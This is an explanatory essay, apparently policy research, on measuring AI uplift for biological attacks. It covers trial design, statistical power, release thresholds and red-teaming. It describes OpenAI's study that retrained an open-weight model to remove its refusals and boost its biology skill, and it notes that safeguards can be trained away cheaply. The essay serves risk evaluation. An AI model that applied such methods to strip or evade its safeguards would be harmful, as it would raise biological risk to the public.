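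It is unclear whether anyone is running a trial with experienced laboratory scientists. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to run one, because it has already run laboratory studies with novices. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute is due to receive another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

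In October 2026, the UK also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The Hindustan Times reports that one of its two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. But its first projects will be to detect outbreaks early and develop vaccines and treatments, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's announcement. The article does not mention an uplift trial.

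The lab should have the biological scientists and the access to the most capable models that an expert trial needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in computing power, model credits and technical support. If the lab tested those companies' models, it would rely on them for access to the product it was judging, so it would need firm rules about who controls the design and publication.

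### A specimen trial with 40 people

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model would help a partly trained attacker. In the trial below, researchers give a short pre-test of troubleshooting and skill with AI to about 200 people who have at least a master's degree in a biological science but no experience with the techniques tested. They recruit 20 from the top tenth and 20 from the rest, and train all 40 to use AI on laboratory problems.

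Each participant works on four harmless laboratory problems, with 20 hours for each. Half of each group does two problems without the new model and then two with it, while the other half does the reverse. Across the trial, people do each problem equally often with and without the model. In both conditions, participants have the internet, the same specialist to consult and the best open-weight model already available, so the trial measures marginal uplift. Everyone earns an hourly wage and a bonus for each step completed. Two graders score each piece of work out of 100 without knowing whether the participant used the new model for it.

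To estimate what this trial could detect, we have to assume how much scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for people's ability, 10 for their true gains from the model, and 10 for luck on each problem. Under these assumptions, people's scores on one problem with the model and another without it have a correlation of about 0.6. The table shows the smallest effects the trial would have 80 percent power to detect.

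| What the researchers want to detect | Smallest effect with 80 percent power, in points |
|---|---|
| Average gain among the 40 participants | 6 |
| Average gain weighted to represent all 200 candidates | 8 |
| Average gain among the 20 strong performers | 9 |
| Difference in gain between the two groups | 13 |

A parallel trial in which the same 40 people did all four problems could reliably detect only an average gain of about 16 points or more. The crossover design is much more sensitive, but what people learn while using the model may carry over to problems they later do without it. If that learning raised their later scores by 6 points, the estimated gain would be about 3 points too low.

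The preregistered main result would be the average gain among the 20 strong performers. Suppose the researchers decide, after a pilot, that a gain of 15 points would be alarming. The 95 percent interval would extend about 7 points on each side of the estimate. If the estimate were 5 points, the interval would run from −2 to 12, which would rule out an average gain of 15. If the estimate were 12 points, the interval would run from 5 to 19, so the researchers could conclude that the model helps but could not tell whether the gain was alarming.

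A trial this small could still miss the few people who gain the most. If 1 percent of trained people gain far more than the rest, a random sample of 40 would have a 67 percent chance of including none of them. If all of those people would score in the top tenth on the pre-test, they would make up a tenth of the strong group, and the chance of missing them would fall to about 12 percent. The pre-test would have to be very good at identifying them to achieve this.

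Because everyone does two problems in each condition, the researchers can check whether the people who gain most on one pair of problems also gain most on the other. Under the assumptions above, they would have only about a 56 percent chance of detecting this pattern across all 40 participants. One person with a true gain of 50 points would be easier to notice, since luck typically changes a participant's average gain by only about 10 points. The researchers could then give that person new problems, with and without the model, to see whether the gain recurs.

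Paying the participants for 3,200 hours of work would cost $320,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. The laboratory, staff, bonuses and screening would cost extra, and the graders would have to make 320 assessments. If nobody in the strong group completed a problem with the model, the true completion rate among similar people could still be as high as 14 percent. The scores could show that the model brings skilled people closer to completing a problem, but 40 people are too few to measure how often it would enable them to finish.

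## Estimating the strongest attacker without a large sample

Even a well-designed trial with 40 skilled people could miss the few who gain the most. A developer can instead ask a few specialists to get as much as possible out of the model, and treat their best result as an estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve. The specialists may be engineers who retrain the model, or biologists and hackers who spend many hours working with it.

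This method estimates a maximum, whereas a trial usually estimates an average. Suppose one attacker in a hundred would find a way to make a model far more useful. A random sample of 12 attackers has an 11 percent chance of including such a person. If 12 specialists each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding the same technique, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one will. That specialist can then show the others, who can check that it works. In a trial, sharing the discovery would spoil the comparison between arms.

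Specialists' failures are also more informative than novices'. If specialists with plenty of time and money cannot get a model to complete a task, less skilled users probably can't either, whereas a novice's failure is weak evidence of what a specialist could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous the larger model could become if an attacker retrained it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is of little use once an attacker can train the refusals away. On one set of questions about planning a biological attack, the version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained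 version scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in dollars). This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. It made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

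The table shows the biology version's results on OpenAI's four tests. The closed model was a version of o3 without refusals, used to approximate what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
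| Long answers on the stages of an attack | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |

On four further tests by SecureBio, the retrained model scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what attackers could do.

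The last row of the table weakens that conclusion the most. Scientists wrote those questions from procedures they had used themselves, focusing on practical steps, and gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on them even before retraining. But OpenAI did not retrain the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Even a model that only matches o3 can add risk, because OpenAI can ban someone who misuses o3 but not someone who runs gpt-oss privately.

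Retraining helped much less with hacking. The model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

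Repeated attempts might have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it could make 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI therefore assumed a very skilled attacker but judged the result against a threshold for novices. This makes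 sense if a skilled team retrains the model and shares it with people who know little biology, but it doesn't show how much the model would help people who already know a lot.

Outside readers also cannot check how close the model came to the threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered thresholds internally, but it did not disclose them.

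### What later releases tested

As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported this kind of test before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model and compares it only with models from 2025. It leaves out malicious retraining because Meta assumes a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor reason, because a non-expert can download a version that somebody else has retrained. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards trained out are already in circulation. Meta says it plans to explore retraining in future evaluations. But the card for its August 2026 model Muse Glimmer, as reproduced on Unsloth's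 *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, compares biology and chemistry scores with those of other open-weight models and mentions no retraining test.

Thinking Machines, an AI company that released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, came closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of the model with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without safeguards. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open-weight models. Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines does not report training them to be better at biology or hacking.

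| Model | Tested with refusals trained out? | Tested after extra training in biology or hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes |
| Code World Model | No | No |
| Inkling | Yes | Not reported |
| Muse Glimmer | Not reported | Not reported |

Each developer concluded that its model would add little risk, but they had tested against very different attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, likewise finds that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

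### Long sessions with specialists

Tests of retrained models measure what the model can do, usually without a person involved. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and work with the model over long sessions. They develop a plan, challenge the model's answers, follow up on the useful ones and abandon dead ends. They then judge how good the plan is and how much the model helped.

This freedom makes red-teaming good at finding rare, large effects. A specialist who notices that the model is unusually good at one part of a problem can spend the next ten hours on that part, whereas trial participants all have to do the same tasks, even if the model is most useful for something else.

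For example, virology and biodefense specialists developed attack scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, the company concluded from all its evaluations that the model saved experts time by giving them specific information, but was weak at original scientific reasoning, misjudged which ideas were feasible and made plans too complicated. These findings help predict who would benefit, because rejecting unworkable ideas takes expertise.

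Anthropic reported that 13 experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. The median is an odd way to summarize an exercise meant to find the maximum, since six of the experts could have answered 3 and it would still be 2. The highest ratings and the reasons for them matter more than the median to the argument about the strongest attackers.

Without a control group, red-teaming cannot show how much the model added. Suppose a virologist using the model writes a plan that graders score at 80 out of 100. If she would have scored 75 alone, the model added 5 points, and if she would have scored 40, it added 40. She can guess what she would have scored alone, but she cannot test the guess by writing the plan again, because she would still know what she has just learned. The better the specialist, the more likely an impressive plan reflects her own knowledge.

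This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because developers have a greater need to measure what a model adds when it is closer to a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### Why the best result is not a ceiling

The best result that specialists achieve is a lower bound on what an attacker could do. An attacker might therefore do better than OpenAI's engineers did, despite the name "worst case."

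How much more is possible depends partly on how good the specialists are. If skill at using a model follows a bell curve among experts, the best of 12 randomly chosen experts is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2. Choosing specialists carefully narrows this gap, but developers don't always know what to look for. Esvelt got far more out of Claude Sonnet 3.5 than ten other trained biologists did, and a developer that had hired only those ten would have thought the model almost useless. Specialists from the same field may also share blind spots, so hiring more of them may help less than these figures would imply.

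OpenAI's engineers were probably better at retraining models than almost any attacker, but they had little specialist data and gave the model only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better tools, more varied data or a combination of several models might have produced higher scores. METR points out that the study also excluded groups with more resources, such as a biology start-up that did major retraining for its own purposes and published the result, perhaps without intending any harm.

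Attackers also have more time. A developer tests a model for a few weeks or months before release, but people can keep working on published weights for years, using methods that did not exist during those tests. A developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to keep searching after a reassuring result, which is a good reason to have outsiders decide when the search is thorough enough.

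For physical work, the error may go the other way. The leading models already did well on biology questions when Hong and colleagues' novices used them, but they made little measurable difference in the laboratory. A retrained model that can answer more questions might be no better at helping someone whose experiment keeps failing. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss handles only text, which makes it less useful for interpreting what someone sees at the bench. That limit protects less than it did in 2025, because an attacker can now combine gpt-oss with an open-weight model that accepts images, such as Inkling.

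A high score on a computer-based test can therefore be lower than the score the best attacker could get from the model, and still overstate how much the model would help with an attack.

### Fixing the attacker's limits in advance

The result of a retraining study depends heavily on what the evaluators train the model on and how much they spend. Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for choosing either. Without one, an evaluator may simulate an attacker so weak that any model looks safe, or so strong that the attacker would hardly need the model.

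One proposal is to fix the attacker's limits before testing begins. Evaluators specify the attacker's skill, available data and computing budget, then get as much as they can from the model within those limits. For example, they might assume two biologists and a programmer with public data, three months and $50,000. The result is an estimate for a particular kind of attacker, and another team can repeat it. Wallace and colleagues partly did this when they described their attacker, but they gave the budget only as an example and did not test how changing it affected the results.

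Repeating the test with different limits would be useful. If the model scores 40 with a budget of $50,000 and 42 with a budget of $5 million, the choice of budget hardly matters. If it scores 40 and 70, the developer needs to consider how likely someone with $5 million is to try.

Computing may be the least important of the three limits. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a safeguard that withstands thousands of steps of retraining. They are unsure whether getting the data would be a serious obstacle. It might be for a novice, since Wallace and colleagues say assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have.

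The limits also have to account for sharing and falling costs. If a well-funded group might publish its retrained version, a lone attacker's budget is irrelevant, because he or she can download that version. If the price of a given amount of training halved every year, a project that costs $1 million at release would cost $125,000 three years later. For weights that nobody can withdraw after publication, evaluators should choose limits that would still be realistic several years later.

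### Combining specialists with a trial

Tests with specialists can show how much someone might achieve with a model, and a trial can show how much of that the model added. A developer can learn both by having specialists and trial participants work on matched problems, with the new model and with the best open-weight model already available. The scores below are invented.

| Group | Score with existing open-weight model | Score with new model | Gain |
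|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Specialists | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The participants' average alone would suggest that the new model adds little. The specialists' score of 80 would look alarming, but it would not show by itself whether the model was responsible. Comparing it with the specialists' score using the existing model suggests that it was, at least for people who know how to use it. If the specialists had scored 78 with the existing model, most of their success would have come from their own ability or from tools that attackers already have. With only a few specialists, either result could be due to luck, so the developer should treat it as a reason for a further test.

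The specialists can make that further test much smaller if they can work out what kind of person gains and on which tasks, because researchers then know whom to recruit. In the earlier example of a large gain for one person in a hundred, recruiting only from the affected group cut the number needed per arm from about 12,500 to roughly two dozen. Researchers can also teach participants the specialists' techniques before the trial. The trial should use new problems, because the specialists' most striking success was probably partly luck.

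A developer should not skip the trial just because specialists gain nothing, since partly trained people may still gain a lot.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports expert red-teaming alongside two trials, but readers cannot compare their results in this way because the specialists and the trial participants had different backgrounds and did different tasks. For an open-weight model, the trial should also use the retrained version, since attackers could make one too. That version may be more dangerous than anything the developer intends to publish. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their retrained version private. A trial would need to keep such weights on the researchers' own computers, record everything participants ask and set only harmless tasks.

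## Using the results in a release decision

To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the leading developers compare their evidence, including trials and tests with specialists, against their published thresholds. Each threshold concerns a particular kind of attacker, so a null result can be strong evidence about one threshold and almost none about another.

### Whose uplift the thresholds concern

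OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two biological thresholds, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, also has two levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarizes the company's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. The table gives the main wording of each.

| Threshold | Whose uplift | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
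| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Give help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical | "An expert" | Enable the expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole process "without human intervention" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Someone with a basic technical background" | "Meaningfully help" that person "synthesize a known weapon" |
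| Anthropic, CB-2 | People trying to develop a new weapon | Succeed in "functionally replacing rare expert talent" |
| Google, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |
| Google, critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Give uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover novices making known weapons and experts making new ones. They largely leave out trained people who use AI to make known weapons, although partly trained people had the most to gain in the earlier calculations. If partly trained people benefit before novices do, a model could add considerable risk before it reaches either threshold. A broad reading of OpenAI's High level would include them, but a developer that tests only beginners would not measure their gain. Google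 instead classifies attackers by resources, so its definition includes a biologist working alone on a small budget but excludes a state weapons program.

The baseline used to measure uplift also matters. OpenAI measures its High capability level against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google measures its levels against a world without generative AI. A trial with an internet-only control arm suits these definitions. A trial that gives the control arm the best open-weight model measures marginal risk, which Google considers at a later stage. If another company's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google treats the risk added by its own release as probably low.

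OpenAI's High level does not specify how many novices the model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, points out that it could mean 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Until that share is specified, no trial can settle whether a model has reached the High level.

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification. But a model that greatly helped an ordinary expert team, without matching the best specialists, could have met the old description and not the new one. Constantin (2026) reported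 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026.

### What the latest assessments relied on

In October 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version of its GPT-6 Astra model, as High but not Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 78.3 percent of one set of questions about biological risk. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. This raised the score to 85 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests.

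OpenAI was right to use the higher figure, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. But the score measures the model's knowledge, not uplift.

Anthropic relies more on work with experts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

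Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise where participants worked on two scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, so by this measure uplift had nearly doubled in two months. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

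Helen King of Google DeepMind told Axios that Google had not reached its critical level by July 2026, citing evaluations that the company runs throughout development (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the safeguards for their novice thresholds. They say they have not crossed the thresholds that concern experts and new weapons, for which trials provide much less evidence.

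### Two ways to misread a trial

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant average effect among novices. The table shows how much this helps with four different questions.

| Question | What the trial contributes |
|---|---|
| Did AI enable most novices to complete the core tasks? | Strong evidence that it did not, since only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed them |
| Did it enable one novice in 10,000 who would otherwise have failed? | Almost nothing |
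| Would it help a trained person make a known weapon? | Very little, because nobody in the trial had that training |
| Would it help an expert develop a new weapon? | Hardly anything, because the tasks used established methods and no experts took part |

To rule out the second possibility with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 30,000 novices to try the tasks with AI and all fail. Even for the first question, the sample does not quite match Anthropic's threshold. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background, according to hugobowne's unofficial restatement in *CB Threat Models*, but some of Hong and colleagues' participants came from the humanities.

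The null average is evidence about only the first question, so a developer can't treat it as proof of safety on the last three. The models' errors in the trial are still somewhat relevant to experts, because an incorrect DNA sequence is also incorrect when an expert asks for it.

The opposite mistake is to take one success as proof of danger. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four beginners with chatbots completed a series of tasks resembling the construction of a virus, but so did five people with the internet alone. If the trial had included only the AI arm, the four successes could have been mistaken for evidence that AI helped. At the internet-only group's success rate, an arm of 77 people has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success even if AI makes no difference. At a base rate of 1 percent, the chance is still 54 percent.

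The same goes for a remarkable plan from a specialist, which calls for a retest on new problems with and without the model.

### From an interval to a decision

A better approach is to calculate the most harm that the data leave open. Before the trial, the developer names the group it is worried about and decides how much added harm from that group it would accept. After the trial, it takes the largest gain consistent with the results, usually the upper end of the 95 percent interval, and calculates:

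*largest added harm = serious attempts × largest gain × chance of completing the rest × harm per success*

This adds one term to the earlier calculation of risk by group, because a trial covers only part of an attack.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights and expects 30 serious attempts by novices over the following ten years. It assumes that someone who could complete the trial's core tasks would have a 1 in 100 chance of completing the rest of an attack, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. It will accept no more than 10 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, but the risk ratios in the next table are those Hong and colleagues reported for the core tasks, applied to their base rate of 6.6 percent.

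| Figure from the trial | Risk ratio | Gain in percentage points | Expected added deaths | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | 0.79 | −1.4 | −4 | Yes |
| Upper end of its interval | 2.62 | 10.7 | 32 | No |
| Estimate from the statistical model | 1.32 | 2.1 | 6 | Yes |
| Upper end of its interval | 2.35 | 8.9 | 27 | No |

Both central estimates would allow publication, but the upper ends of both ranges would prevent it. The developer agreed beforehand not to publish unless it could rule out a gain large enough to cause 32 deaths. The trial did not rule that out, though it also did not show that the model would cause that many deaths.

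The upper end of the interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. The table holds the base rate fixed. Standard methods that estimate the difference between the arms directly give an upper end of about 6 or 7 points, or roughly 20 deaths. This is still above the limit, but in a closer case the choice of method could change the decision, so the developer should specify the method in the plan.

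The developer can also work backward from the limit to calculate how large a trial it needs. With these assumptions, 10 deaths corresponds to a gain of 3.3 percentage points. If the model makes no difference and the base rate is 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 870 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gain that large. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. A developer that did this calculation first would know that a trial of that size was unlikely to show whether the model stays within the limit.

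The other three terms matter as much as the trial, and their values are mostly guesses. If the chance of completing the rest of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the highest figure in the table would fall from 32 deaths to about 3, and the developer could publish. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it estimates harm for each scenario from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment. It called these estimates highly uncertain but useful for deciding which scenarios deserve attention.

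Using a pessimistic value for every term quickly makes the overall estimate extreme. Suppose three of the terms are independent and equally uncertain, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives roughly the 99.8th percentile of the product. It would be better to choose a range for each term, repeatedly draw a value from every range, and compare the 95th percentile of the results with the limit. The developer should publish the ranges so that readers can try their own.

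### When safeguards cannot be tightened later

Trials take much longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial ran. Righetti, writing for METR, therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial found that AI helped more than expected, companies could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

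Developers can change the safeguards on models they host. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that the model blocked by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The model still blocked requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could restore the other blocks if a later trial gave it reason to.

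Righetti acknowledges that his proposal does not work for releases that a developer cannot roll back. In the previous example, thirty attempts over ten years is 1.5 attempts every six months. If the developer hosted the model and ran another trial after six months, the highest gain in the table would produce about 1.6 expected deaths before the new results arrived, well within the limit of 10. If the developer published the weights, the same gain would produce 32 expected deaths over ten years, so under the same limit the developer could host the model but not publish it.

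This advantage depends on the next trial being informative. If every trial were as inconclusive as the first, the developer would take the same risk every six months and still reach 32 expected deaths after ten years. Combining the results of successive trials would narrow the interval, but only if the models were similar enough to compare. The developer also has to be able to act on what it learns. Righetti points out that safeguards can take months to build, so he advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. If the developer in the example needed another six months, the expected deaths would double to 3.2. An attacker who obtained a plan before the safeguards were tightened would also still have it.

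Hosting also lets a developer apply different safeguards to different users, which it cannot do once it publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

Google recognizes that publishing weights may let users remove safeguards, and recommends strong security for the weights of a model that reaches its critical level. It makes an exception if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, but gives no number for that judgment. Publication can also affect other companies' decisions. Google considers what other public models can do, so another company's open-weight release with few safeguards gives it a reason to accept weaker safeguards on its own models.

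A developer that wants to publish weights can host the model first. During that time, it could run a trial in which trained people use a version without refusals in a secure setting, and publish the weights only if the upper bound on uplift falls below the limit. This would delay the benefits of open release by several months. Hosted access would also give attackers less than the weights would, so a lack of reported misuse while the model is hosted would not prove that publication was safe.

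### Could any null result be enough?

Someone worried about the most capable and determined attackers can answer every null result by proposing a smaller group with a larger gain. If 77 novices fail, the critic can say that one in a thousand might have succeeded, and if 3,000 fail, that one in 100,000 might have. A developer could fairly complain that no evidence would satisfy such a critic.

One reply is to agree before the trial which group matters, how large a gain would be unacceptable, and how low the upper bound must be. Suppose the group is biologists with doctorates. The earlier headcount gave 0.2 malicious people among them, and we can assume each makes one attempt. If someone who completed the trial's task had a 1 in 10 chance of completing the rest of an attack, and a success would kill 10,000 people, a limit of 10 expected deaths corresponds to a gain of 5 percentage points.

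The 12 failures with Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's virus trial are consistent with a success rate of up to 22 percent. In this example, that rate would mean up to 44 expected deaths, so the trial is not reassuring enough. If 59 biologists tried and all failed, the upper limit would fall to 5 percent and the critic would have to accept the result. Finding 59 biologists would be difficult but possible.

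The critic might reply that a few of those biologists could gain far more than the rest. The bound on the group's average already accounts for their gains, unless they are also more likely to attack or do more harm when they succeed. If they are ten times as likely to attack as the average biologist, the average gain among attackers could be ten times the average gain in the trial. The acceptable gain in the trial would then fall to 0.5 points, and about 600 biologists would have to fail. The critic should therefore also have to state this multiplier in advance. The dispute would then be about how strongly malice correlates with the ability to benefit from AI. Historical cases and intelligence about attackers may be more useful for answering that than another trial.

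The reply has several weaknesses. Nobody knows the multiplier, and an uplift trial cannot measure it. The people who agree on the groups may overlook the one that matters, such as skilled users of AI with no training in biology. Each group also needs its own limit, since ten groups that each add just under 10 expected deaths could together add nearly 100. The result applies only to the model as people could use it during the trial.

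Agreeing on the group and the limit in advance also helps little if the developer can change them later. The developer usually chooses both, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise CB-2, but an outsider cannot easily check whether a new definition makes a threshold harder to reach. When a developer changes a threshold, it could report whether its current models would have crossed the old one, and an independent body could keep the dated original.

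For some groups, no affordable trial could bring the upper bound below the limit. In that case the critic's position is reasonable, but it is an argument against publishing the weights at all, and the critic should not present it as a request for another study. A developer that publishes anyway should acknowledge that it is accepting a risk it could not rule out.
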